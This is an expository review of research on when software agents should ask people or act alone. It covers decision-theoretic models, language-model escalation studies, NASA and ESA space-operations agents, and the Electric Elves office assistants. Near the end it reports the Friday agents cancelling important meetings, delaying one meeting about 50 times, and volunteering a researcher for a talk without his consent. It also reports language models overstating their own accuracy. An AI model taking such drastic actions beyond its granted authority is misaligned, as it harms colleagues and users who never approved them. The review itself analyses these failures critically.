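Scerri and colleagues found that extra time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. Someone very unlikely to answer probably won't do so in the added time, and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it. They also proved that no fixed number of postponements is always best, because each number is optimal for some combination of penalties and reply rates.

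### From the equations to a decision plan

The equations compare strategies for one set of conditions, but a user's chance of replying changes when she leaves her office. Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

For a meeting, the state includes who has control, whether the user has replied, where the user is, the original meeting time and the time left before the current one. Time is divided so finely that each meeting has 2,800 states. The agent can ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend. The reward rises if the meeting succeeds and if the user is present, and falls when the agent keeps colleagues waiting, changes the schedule or contacts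 the user. A fourth delay carries an infinite penalty, so the agent never chooses it.

A standard algorithm called value iteration then calculates the value V of each state s:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R is the immediate reward and P is the probability of moving to state s′. The algorithm starts with rough values and repeats the calculation for every state until the values settle. The decision plan is a table of the best action in each state, which the agent consults as events unfold. Under one such plan, the agent asked the user, waited when no answer came, and then delayed the meeting by 15 minutes without the user's approval. If the user had moved somewhere else in the meantime, the table might have given a different action.

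A Markov decision process is unnecessary when conditions hardly vary. Scerri and colleagues replaced the one that decided when to stop taking bids for a research talk with three lines of code for HA. When they replayed the logs of three auctions, the short program closed them at roughly the same times as the Markov decision process.

### Rules that users add

A designer's estimates may not fit a particular user, and few users can express what they know as probabilities and rewards. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users state constraints. A user can forbid a state or action, so the plan must reach or perform it with probability 0, or require one, which sets the probability to 1. Some users forbade meetings at noon to protect their lunch. A user who always answers when in her office could forbid every action except asking her there.

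These constraints also restrict earlier steps in the plan. If a user forbids noon meetings, an agent with a meeting at 11:45 may not delay it by 15 minutes. If other constraints rule out every other action in that state, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that has any chance of leading to it.

The algorithm gives each state three values instead of one: whether the plan risks breaking a prohibition from there, which requirements the plan will meet, and the expected utility. It compares actions on the first value, then on the second, and on utility only if they tie on both. A gain in utility can therefore never justify breaking a prohibition. Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the plan breaks a prohibition with probability zero exactly when the first value indicates no such risk. Constraints also save computing time. In one version of the problem,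 ten constraints collected from users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%.

These constraints are policies, but they rely on the agent to follow them. The proof covers only the transitions in the model, so if a colleague can move the meeting to noon and the model has no such transition, the proof does not rule out a noon meeting.

### When the agent asks most

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for changing the schedule in their simulation and counted the states in which the agent's plan was to ask a person. As the penalty increased, the number of these states rose and then fell, so the agent was least autonomous when the penalty was moderate.

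When changing the schedule causes little disruption, the agent can decide alone because a mistaken delay does little harm. When a change would be very disruptive, the agent can be confident that it should leave the schedule as it is. In between, the right decision depends on whether the user will really be late, which the user knows better than the agent.

The agent also asked in the most states when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was moderate, but for a different reason. When the penalty was high, the agent acted alone to avoid waiting for a reply, even though its own decision was poor. A person who sees an agent act without asking therefore cannot conclude that the agent is confident. The counts give every state equal weight, including states that rarely occur, so they do not show how often a user would receive a question.

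### Testing the assumptions

In the worked example, the agent's expected utility depends heavily on knowing the reply rate. Suppose the agent believes that the mean reply time is 10 minutes when it is really an hour. It waits 10 minutes, usually gets no answer, and ends up with an expected utility of 4.8, which is lower than if it had never asked. The exponential distribution adds to the problem, because under it ten minutes of silence is no evidence that the person is away. Tracking the user's location, as Electric Elves did, helps. *Coordinates* describes a more direct approach, a system that forecasts whether people will attend the meetings in their calendars and how interruptible they will be.

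The general model can account for human error by giving a less reliable person a lower qH(t). But in the office version, Scerri and colleagues assumed that any reply was correct. For example, a user who said she needed 15 more minutes would arrive in exactly 15. This assumption overstates the value of asking. If the human decision in the worked example were worth 7 instead of 10, the best time limit would drop to two and a half minutes and asking would gain only about 0.1.

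The utilities are the hardest inputs to check. Scerri and colleagues chose a penalty for waiting that rises exponentially, partly because it makes the mathematics cleaner. For a user in her office, waiting indefinitely then had a value of −277 for a small meeting and about −7 trillion for a large one, compared with about 15 for acting alone. No late arrival does that much damage, and although the ranking may still be right, it follows almost entirely from the assumed curve. Their sensitivity tests are more reassuring. Their penalties for delays and for using colleagues' time lay in ranges where small changes barely altered the plan. The plan was more sensitive to the value of holding the meeting without the user, but their chosen setting was again in a stable range. *Coordinates* has users put a dollar value on being interrupted at different times. The values are therefore the users' own,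 but people may find it hard to give consistent answers.

### Language-model agents that ask or defer

Versions of the older rules are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to have an agent escalate when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. For long tasks, it describes an agent that notifies a person and pauses until they approve, which is strategy H. Pausing this way is reasonable for an irreversible action. If the person's decision in the worked example were worth 400 more than the agent's instead of 4, the best time limit would be about 17 hours. For a small overspend, the same pause could do far more harm than it prevents.

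Several newer models derive the threshold from costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the person's labour to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%. Their model assumes that there is no waiting time and that the recorded human decision is correct by definition. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) relaxes the second assumption for agents that escalate to a more senior language-model agent. At the last step of a task, its threshold is the senior agent's reliability minus the same cost ratio. In the example above, a senior agent that is right 90% of the time would lower the threshold from 75% to 65%.

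When choosing which cases to pass on, an agent should also consider the person's likely error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the best rule does not simply defer where the model is most uncertain, because the other party may be no better on those cases. The survey also separates deferral from clarification, in which the agent gets information from the person but keeps control of the decision. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes an approach between the two, in which a system learns to correct an expert's answer instead of adopting it unchanged, as the usual method does.

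All these rules depend on the probability that the agent is right, which language models estimate poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often it escalated. Some models switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at a stated accuracy of about 55%, others only above 90%, and a model's size did not predict where it switched. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

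Telling a small Qwen model the relative costs and letting it reason at length raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 62% to 79%. Training it to calculate the expected cost step by step raised that share to almost 100%, even on a kind of task it had not been trained on. But these prompts included the model's accuracy rate. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. It is evidently easier to teach a model to do the calculation than to estimate its own accuracy, which the calculation requires.

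The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns probabilities to what the user might want and calculates the value of the best action now. For each possible question, it simulates the likely answers, updates the probabilities, and calculates the average value of the best action afterwards. It asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, so it never asks a question that would leave its action unchanged. It also asks more when the stakes are higher, as in a test where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

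This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. In one series of tests, at a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65. It did worse at higher costs, scoring −0.96 at 0.20 per question, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so this agent probably overestimated what it would learn. The designers still supplied the utilities, and every question had the same cost.

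An agent must also notice when it lacks information it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Leading models of early 2026 completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask. A simulated person was always available and answered relevant questions at once, so slow replies cannot explain the drop. Many gaps became apparent only during the work. When one model could see only the task description, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its completion rate, which suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

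Most of this work leaves out the delay that was central to Scerri and colleagues' model. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes it in a model of a situation that the earlier researchers had left for future work, in which many decisions compete for one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. An agent that has asked can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

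Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the work continues. In one example, adding one unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge how well it uses a person's time. They also prove that no score calculated separately for each task can always put the questions in the best order. In another example, the person should answer urgent task A before task B, but once a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free.

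One method for deciding when to ask a person estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three simple rules for when to ask. When its estimates of the person's availability or of a search's chance of success were wrong, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, although the worst single case was 10% above. In a small trial with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks, it saved 11% over a method that ignored competition for the person's attention when the person was rarely available and searches had a high cost, but little or nothing when the person was always available.

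Wang and colleagues still assume that the person's answers are correct and that the person's availability is known. Their agents also never take control back by acting on a guess. This fits the earlier result of Scerri and colleagues, who showed that an agent should leave a question with the person indefinitely when the waiting cost rises at a steady rate and the person is equally likely to be available in every period. Both conditions hold in Wang and colleagues' model. An agent facing a deadline would need the option to guess.

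## Trials and operations for space missions

Space missions put distance between an agent and many of the people in charge of it. Mission control on Earth traditionally leaves astronauts little freedom to decide for themselves. That works on the space station, where the crew can get answers almost at once. On a mission to Mars, a radio signal can take up to 22 minutes each way, according to *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions* (Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2010), so a reply from Earth can take 44 minutes even if somebody answers immediately. In the worked example of the previous section, that wait would subtract almost 39 from a decision worth 10, so an agent with a decision that urgent should not ask Earth.

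An agent could ask the crew, but a crew is small, and no one on it supervises the agent full-time. The astronaut who could answer may be asleep, in a spacesuit or busy with the same emergency. The designers of KAoS argued that people can trust an agent more if they can change its rules as soon as they see a problem. On Mars, a rule change from Earth would arrive up to 22 minutes late, or not at all during a loss of signal, and the old rules would apply until it arrived.

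### A simulated day on the station

The designers of the Personal Satellite Assistant wanted its rules to fit how astronauts work, so they began by modelling the crew. In *Human-Agent Teamwork and Adjustable Autonomy in Practice*, Sierhuis, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a simulation of daily life on the station. It was written in Brahms, a language for modelling work that NASA's Ames Research Center used for many of its agent projects.

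In Brahms, each simulated person or machine has a location and a set of beliefs, which may differ from the facts of the simulated world. When an agent's beliefs meet certain conditions, it starts an activity, which takes time and can change both the facts and the beliefs. For example, an astronaut who believes that a wrench is in its rack flies there, notices that it is missing, forms a new belief and starts to search, so her next task begins late. An ordinary task list would include fetching the wrench but not the search or the delay.

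The model covered a three-person crew's scheduled tasks, meals, sleep and conference calls with the ground, along with a "job jar" of chores for spare moments. It also included a map of the station, because astronauts spend time flying around looking for tools. The crew was spending much more time on maintenance than NASA had planned, and the researchers wanted to find tedious work that a robot could take over.

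Connecting KAoS to Brahms let the researchers impose KAoS policies on the simulated agents. They were experimenting with notification policies. When something important happens, the software compares the utility of telling the astronaut, acting without interrupting her and doing nothing. If it tells her, it decides how based on the urgency, her location and what she is doing. Other policies would state when a robot may or must interrupt a person for guidance.

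No astronaut worked with the robot in these studies. Bradshaw and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether Brahms could represent the robot, an astronaut and the station's sensors. Engineers also floated a prototype on a cushion of air and moved it from point to point across a table. *Adjustably Autonomous Multi-agent Plan Execution with an Internal Spacecraft Free-Flying Robot Prototype* (Dorais and Nicewarner, 2003) describes the planning and diagnosis software and a ground facility for developing it. This work could show that the parts functioned. Because a simulated crew behaves as its programmers expect, it can reveal scheduling conflicts but not whether real astronauts would find the robot irritating.

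### Mobile Agents in the desert

From 2001 to 2006, NASA researchers developed a system called Mobile Agents and took it into Mars-like terrain, mainly at the Mars Desert Research Station, a mock habitat in Utah that belongs to the Mars Society. They hoped to automate part of the job of the Apollo CapCom, the one astronaut in mission control who spoke directly to the crew on the Moon (Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2005, *Automating CapCom Using Mobile Agents and Robotic Assistants*). The CapCom kept track of the time, the crew's location and the equipment they had put down, and directed them when they ran late or lost their way.

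A CapCom on Earth could not do the job for a crew on Mars, so one astronaut would stay in the habitat as "HabCom". Each person, vehicle and robot had a personal agent, and the astronauts spoke to theirs. HabCom's agent tracked the explorers' position, health and schedule, and raised an alarm when a value crossed a threshold. The explorers' own agents stored their scientific data and passed their commands to a robot.

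The users were mostly researchers. Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues (2004) report in *The Mobile Agents Integrated Field Test* that more than twenty scientists and engineers spent two weeks at the Utah station in April 2003. In the 2004 test, according to Spaceflight Now, the "astronaut explorers" did real fieldwork, looking for geological evidence of past water. A robot followed geologists for about 150 metres through a narrow, winding canyon. It followed their spoken commands to take photographs, to move, and to wait at a given spot to relay the wireless signal. Eighteen people took part in April 2005. Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues describe those two weeks in *The Mobile Agents 2005 Field Test at MDRS* as a mixture of system integration and experiments.

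The largest test, held near Meteor Crater in Arizona in September 2006, linked a support centre in Houston with people in pressurised spacesuits and a prototype rover (Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2007, *Mobile Agents Integrate Astronauts, Rover, and Mission Support in Desert-RATS Mission Simulation*). A flight controller in Houston could command the rover by speaking to a personal agent. The test was the first time the system had worked end to end.

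In the design, KAoS carried messages between agents, helped them recover when a message failed, and set bounds on what they could do. The policies for teamwork, however, lagged behind the field tests. Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues listed the problems in *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*. Communication often broke down, which is unsurprising on a wireless network that had to reach explorers 5 to 10 kilometres from the habitat. The agents had no model of teamwork, so they could handle only one request at a time and could not recognise that several requests served the same goal. If one astronaut asked for a photograph while another was sending the robot to a new position, the software could not work out which request should come first or tell the astronaut who had to wait about the delay.

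These breakdowns showed the designers clear faults to work on, but do not prove that policies would have fixed them. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to add teamwork policies in later tests and to keep final authority with people.

The researchers also proposed measures that would have tested the central claims about policy. They defined predictability as how closely people's expectations of an agent matched its behaviour, and controllability as how quickly an authorised person could stop, prevent or start an action. They also wanted to measure how long an agent could work before it needed attention and how long each interaction took. In the laboratory, they intended to give operators a second task to see how performance changed as workload increased. With these measurements, they could have compared a crew that knew the robot's policies with one that did not.

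Bradshaw and colleagues wanted to hide the existing policy editor from astronauts because it suited technical specialists. Astronauts would seem to be giving the robot advice while the software created and deleted policies in the background. This would make rules much easier to write, but it might have made the robot less predictable to the astronauts. An astronaut who says "wait here" may not realise that she has created a standing rule, in which case she cannot predict its effects.

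### Agents that took over a job in mission control

The longest test of agents in space operations took place in an office in Houston. The Orbital Communications Adapter (OCA) officer was a flight controller who transferred files to and from the space station, including schedules, procedures, email, photographs and newspapers. After each transfer, the officer made the same change on a ground copy of the station's computers, which controllers used to investigate faults without disturbing the crew's machines. The networks had different security levels and were not connected, so officers carried the files between them on USB sticks.

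In *NASA's OCA Mirroring System*, Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues describe the agents that took over this copying, known as mirroring. For six months, computer scientists and ethnographers studied the officers at work and modelled the job in Brahms. They ran the model on the actual traffic of November 2006, 3,843 files, and then ran a second version in which agents did the mirroring. The officer's time on mirroring fell from about 6% of an eight-hour shift to 0.4%, or from 29 minutes to 2. Three programmers turned the simulated agents into working software in a month, but it took six months to persuade NASA's engineering boards to let it connect the three networks.

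The officers kept control of individual decisions. One agent read the log of transfers, and another applied rules to each file and proposed whether to mirror it. The officer could accept the proposal or change it to "mirror", "don't mirror" or "mirror manually". When a copy failed, the agents reported the error and the officer dealt with it. The agents also wrote much of the log that the officer handed to the next shift. The officers insisted on being able to return to the manual process at any time, and trainees still had to learn it.

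The system, called OCAMS, went into service in the summer of 2008. By 1 December it had processed 128,311 files and mirrored 19,711 of them. About 14% of the mirrored files, or roughly 17 a day, had a problem that required the officer's attention. All 38 qualified officers had learned to use the system, and about ten used it regularly.

Sierhuis and colleagues estimated that OCAMS saved 79% of the time spent on mirroring, compared with the 93% that the simulation had predicted. Nobody obtained the 79% by timing the officers. The estimate assumes that the simulation was right about the files that went smoothly and that each problem file took as long as mirroring by hand:

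0.4% + 14% × 6% ≈ 1.24% of a shift

This is about a fifth of the original 6%. If finding out why an automatic copy failed takes longer than making one by hand, the true saving was smaller.

The 14% also includes only problems that were noticed. If an agent wrongly decided to leave a file out and the officer accepted the decision, the error would not appear as a failure. Sierhuis and colleagues do not report how often officers changed a proposal or how many wrong proposals they missed.

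The evidence about trust is similarly indirect. Sierhuis and colleagues report complete user acceptance and say that the officers liked OCAMS very much. They probably liked it partly because it took over a job they found cumbersome and annoying. They had also helped design the system and had checked the simulations against their own experience. Their use of OCAMS is good evidence that they relied on it, but it doesn't show how much they trusted its decisions or whether they trusted the right ones.

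### How OCAMS gained authority

Over the next three years, NASA gave the agents more to do. Hall, Clancey and colleagues, in *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks*, describe four releases:

| Release | Date | What the agents could newly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | July 2008 | Mirror files on the ground |
| 2 | March 2009 | Archive and delete files |
| 3 | September 2009 | Deliver files to the people who needed them and notify them |
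| 4 | Summer 2011 | Send files to the station and bring files back after the required approvals |

The first release ran on a separate computer, mainly because the officers' own machines were too old. Controllers could therefore isolate OCAMS if they suspected it of causing trouble, which reassured security staff and managers who doubted that automation belonged in mission control. By the third release, OCAMS had automated 80–90% of the officers' work on the ground and was assessing almost 10,000 files a week.

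The second release included a prototype editor that let officers change the rules for processing files. Hall and colleagues thought that without it the system would probably have been unusable, because every change would have had to go through the developers. Their judgement is among the best support from practice for the idea that people need to be able to change an agent's rules without rewriting the agent, though their reason is a practical one, flexibility in daily work.

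The fourth release had rules that closely resemble authorization policies. When a user requested a file transfer, OCAMS compared the request with a library of procedures. Each procedure specified the permitted operations, the directories and file names they could involve, who could make the request and who had to approve it. One procedure might cover sending a command file to a camera on the station and then retrieving the photographs. The flight director and any other required controllers still had to approve the transfer, but an officer no longer had to carry it out.

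OCAMS was partly meant to save the OCA officer's salary. In 2007 managers had asked for a 30% cut in operating costs by 2012, the year Hall and colleagues expected to eliminate the officer's position. Other planners would take on any remaining administration. According to Ejenta's *Introduction* to Brahms, OCAMS has done all of the officer's former work since 2012 and saves more than $2 million a year. Ejenta licenses Brahms, so it has an interest in the system's success.

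Removing the position also changed what oversight was possible. In 2008 an officer who knew the manual job reviewed the agents' proposals during every shift, but a few years later nobody would have that as a full-time role. A team can return to an old process only while somebody still knows it. Another project in the same branch needed that fallback after it automated the preparation of messages to the crew. The commercial product it used sometimes spoiled the messages' format and in rare cases lost part of their content. The crew and the controllers noticed, and the team went back to the old process until it had a replacement, about six months after the first release.

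The low stakes also limit what can be inferred from OCAMS about other agents. NASA did not consider the schedules and procedure updates in this traffic critical to the safety of the crew or the station, so it could modernise these systems relatively freely. Approval would have been harder to get for an agent in charge of life support, and an unnoticed error would do much more harm.

### Designing a team by switching rules on and off

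The European Space Agency funded work on a more ambitious helper for missions to the Moon and Mars. In *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues describe a distributed system meant to help crews and machines handle unexpected and dangerous situations on their own. Each astronaut would have an electronic partner, or "ePartner".

van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Policy-based design of human-machine collaboration in manned space missions*, used KAoS to design the organisation of such a team. In their scenario, an astronaut with hypothermia has to get back to the habitat. The team as a whole has an obligation to keep its members safe, but a shared obligation does not say who should drive the rover. Fifteen policies translated it into duties for individuals. One typical policy required a team member who had finished a requested action to tell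 whoever had requested it.

The designers could switch some of these policies on or off to change how members took the lead, coordinated their plans and divided up tasks. This produced eight teams from the same members. Some relied heavily on a central authority, while others left individuals more freedom. All eight rescued the astronaut in simulation.

The result shows that designers can reorganise a team by changing its policies, but the rescue was too easy to show which organisation is best. Harder conditions would probably reveal differences. A team that waits for its leader to assign every task will stall if the leader collapses, while one whose members act freely may send two rovers to the same patient and leave nobody to prepare the habitat. The designers planned to compare teams under delays, network interruptions and the loss of a member, the conditions that matter most in space.

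Smets and colleagues then combined KAoS with Brahms. A simulated agent queried KAoS about whether a policy allowed an action, then decided for itself what to do, because agents had to be able to disobey. Johnson and colleagues' robots used the same policy software, but with external enforcement. Relying on self-compliance instead was reasonable for a simulation of people, who can ignore rules.

The pilot by Smets and colleagues again used a medical emergency as its scenario. The heater in an astronaut's spacesuit breaks and he faints. His colleague Brenda drives him back to the habitat, giving first aid on the way. During the drive, her ePartner learns that a crater blocks the route and proposes another. She can follow the policy and take the new route, or ignore it and crash. The pilot ran as a simulation, and Smets and colleagues intended to add human participants later. People had taken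 part in two earlier studies of the assistant, one in a virtual environment and one on volcanic ground, but the agents in those studies were simulated.

The diversion was always right, so the scenario could test obedience but not judgement. A more revealing version would sometimes give Brenda a bad rule, such as one based on an old map with a crater in the wrong place. Researchers could then see whether people follow good rules and override bad ones, as a crew out of contact with Earth would have to.

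### A crew assistant in a sealed habitat

More recent studies have tested Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University, on people who lived like a crew for weeks. It detects anomalies in a spacecraft's life-support systems, diagnoses them and recommends a course of action to the astronauts. Later features let it take the initiative in a conversation and explain its recommendations, according to the university's BHP Lab. The crew carries out the repair, so anyone who disagrees with the assistant can ignore it. Daphne-AT has less authority than the agents in OCAMS, and these studies tested its advice, not policies that govern its actions.

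In the laboratory experiment, twelve participants each tried to resolve five anomalies in a session with the assistant and five in a session without it. The experiment measured the number of anomalies resolved and the time taken, and used questionnaires to assess workload, trust and situational awareness, or a person's grasp of what is going on (Josan, 2022, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT*). Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) found that people resolved more anomalies in less time with the assistant. Their workload also fell, but their situational awareness did not change significantly. Since the same people worked under both conditions, differences in ability between participants cannot explain the benefit.

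The researchers then took Daphne-AT to NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat for analogue missions. Eight crews of four, including engineers, pilots and other professionals, each spent 45 days inside. Texas A&M Engineering reported that this time the assistant did not significantly affect how long participants took to resolve anomalies. Daniel Selva, who leads the research, thought the professionals' training and experience explained part of the difference. They also had more time with the assistant, and the researchers had a limited number of anomalies to show them. TWiT (2025), a podcast network, listed trust and task complexity among the influences Selva discussed in an interview.

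If Selva is right, a laboratory study of less experienced people can greatly overstate how much an assistant will help a trained crew. But failing to find a significant effect does not prove that there was none. Members of a crew train together and learn from one another, so the number of crews may matter more than the number of people. A study that compares eight crews with and without an assistant has an 80% chance of detecting an average time saving only if it is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The study could easily miss a smaller saving that would still be valuable in an emergency.

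Participants in HERA filled in the same trust questionnaire as those in the laboratory. The ratings alone cannot show whether that trust was calibrated. Observing what crews do when Daphne-AT's diagnosis is wrong would be especially useful. A crew that checks every recommendation may look inefficient because it takes longer, but still be using the assistant well.

### Free-flying robots and AI-planned drives on Mars

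NASA's three Astrobees, cube-shaped free-flying robots that move with fans, arrived on the space station in 2019. Operators on the ground can run them without help from the crew. In a 2025 test, Stanford researchers used a machine-learning model to suggest a first draft of the robot's path. A conventional program then refined the draft to meet the safety constraints, which the model could not override. This is a sensible way to use a component whose errors are hard to predict. The suggestions made planning 50–60% faster, though faster planning is not evidence that astronauts trust the system.

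A language model planned the routes for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars, on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, but for these drives engineers gave the job to Claude, a model from Anthropic. Claude used images from orbit and data on slopes to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote the route in the rover's command language. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

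The route went through several checks before the engineers sent it:

1. Claude reviewed its own waypoints and revised them.
2. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover. It checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions, and tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software.
3. Rover drivers reviewed the plan and made small changes. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more finely because images from the ground gave them a clearer view. Claude had not seen those images.

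People had complete authority over the plan until they sent it. After that, the signal delay meant no one could steer the rover or stop it in time to avoid an obstacle, so safety depended on the plan and the rover's navigation software.

The drivers' review drew on information that the other checks lacked. A model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes, and a simulator can test a route only against the terrain in its data. Human approval is most valuable when the reviewer has information that the agent has not seen.

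The engineers estimated that the method could halve the time needed to plan a route. The actual saving will depend partly on how carefully people continue to review the plans. Two successful drives give little evidence of how often the model makes a dangerous mistake. Even if one plan in four were unsafe, two in a row would both be safe 56% of the time. Because the drivers corrected the plans first, the drives tested the model and its reviewers together.

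### What small expert crews can show

| Case | People involved | What researchers measured or observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Satellite Assistant | A simulated crew | Whether the software could represent the robot and its surroundings |
| Mobile Agents | Teams of about twenty scientists and engineers | Whether the system worked in the field, and where it broke down |
| OCAMS | 38 flight controllers | Files processed, known failures, estimated time saved and users' opinions |
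| European crew assistant with policies | Simulated astronauts | Whether each team completed a rescue |
| Daphne-AT | 12 people in the laboratory and 32 in the habitat | Performance, workload, awareness and reported trust |
| Perseverance | Engineers and rover drivers | Results of the simulation, changes to the plan and distance driven |

Only the Daphne-AT studies measured trust with an established questionnaire. None of these results shows what proportion of an agent's errors people caught, which would be the most direct measure of their oversight. Researchers could measure this by planting errors. For example, they could have given OCAMS officers some wrong proposals on unimportant files, or shown a HERA crew some wrong diagnoses, and counted how many the officers or crew accepted. They would also need to count the correct proposals and diagnoses that people rejected, since someone who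 rejects everything catches every error.

Expert crews are particularly good at finding problems that designers have missed, because they know the real job and notice when a tool does not fit it. A single crew member can discover that a robot cannot handle two requests. It is also their behaviour that matters, as the contrast between the laboratory and HERA shows. But NASA selects such people for skill and motivation, and they may compensate for faults so well that the faults never appear in the results.

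A long-running operation such as OCAMS only partly solves the problem of small samples. With almost 20,000 mirrored files, the 14% failure rate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point if failures were independent. But the records cover only about ten regular officers, who shared their training and handed work to one another. Running the system for more months would add many thousands of files but hardly any new officers.

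## Office assistants in daily use: Electric Elves and CALO

Like the file-transfer agents in Houston, Electric Elves had only about ten regular users, but its agents made decisions about those users' working days. An agent might decide whether a meeting should wait for its user, whether its user would volunteer to give a talk, or what to order for lunch. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built the system. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) report in *Electric Elves* that they deployed it in their own research organisation, so its first users were its builders and their colleagues.

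Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. When its user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other attendees' agents. It could also offer its user as a speaker, order meals and post the user's location on a web page. Friday contacted its user through a dialog box on their workstation, a mobile phone or a handheld computer. A GPS receiver attached to the handheld tracked the user's location.

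### A first version that learned from examples

Scerri and colleagues based the first version of Friday on an earlier meeting scheduler that had learned its user's preferences. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5 used those replies to build a second tree, which determined when Friday would ask and when it would act alone.

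The second tree worked like an authorization policy, but no one had written its rules. A user who let Friday reschedule a few small meetings had not said how far that permission went, so the learning program had to infer its limits from a limited set of cases.

Early tests were promising, but the agents soon left people waiting. If the tree called for a question, Friday waited indefinitely for the answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted alone. Performance improved, and they began to run the agents day and night. Four serious failures followed:

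| What Friday did | Cause | How the second version avoids it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled a researcher's meeting with the division director | It over-generalised from its training examples | A mistaken cancellation carries a large cost, so Friday asks first |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit ran out and forced a decision that Friday got wrong | Friday can postpone the meeting to give the user more time to reply |
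| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else | Friday plans ahead and prefers one long delay to many short ones |
| Volunteered a researcher for a talk he was unwilling to give | It over-generalised from a few examples, then acted when the time limit ran out | Friday allows more time for an answer when its own decision is risky |

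The cancelled meeting with the director shows a limit of learning from a user's past answers. C4.5 learns to predict the user's usual answer. By default, it gives a wrong guess about a meeting with the director the same weight as one about coffee with a colleague, so a decision tree could be right nearly all the time and still make its few errors where they do the most damage.

The delays had a different cause, because Friday did not misjudge what its user wanted. Delaying a meeting by five minutes is sensible when the user seems to be five minutes away, and Friday had no reason to stop if it considered each delay separately. But almost 50 such delays add up to about four hours. A one-line policy limiting the number of delays would have stopped Friday without better predictions. The other attendees suffered most, and they had not trained this Friday and had no say in its rules.

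The time limit also left Friday free to choose a drastic action. If the designers had allowed only mild actions after a time-out, such as one short delay, Friday could not have cancelled the weekly meeting, however poor its judgement.

Scerri and colleagues thought that C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle the special cases, but only from a very large amount of training data. In an office, that data comes from real meetings, so the group would have had to put up with many more mistakes while the agents collected it.

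### Seven months with the second version

The second version compared the expected utilities of asking, waiting, delaying and deciding (see the section on decision theory). Ten members of the research group used it heavily from June to December 2000. Five to ten Friday agents usually ran around the clock, and visitors sometimes got temporary ones. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later review of what went wrong, gives the team's size as almost a dozen agents.

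The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some people and over 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. Friday usually made half or more of these delays itself, and people made the rest by hand. For a typical user, then, Friday delayed at least a quarter of all meetings on its own.

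That is a lot of delegated authority, and Scerri and colleagues reasonably took the mixture of automatic and manual delays as a sign that people needed to be able to share control. It is weaker evidence of whether the delays were good ones. The agents' decision plans favoured postponing. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the plan was to delay twice, ask the user, delay again and then decide. Some of those delays gave a late colleague time to arrive, but others may have given an unsure agent more time. A count of delays cannot separate the two, and Scerri and colleagues do not compare it with how often the group moved meetings before it had agents.

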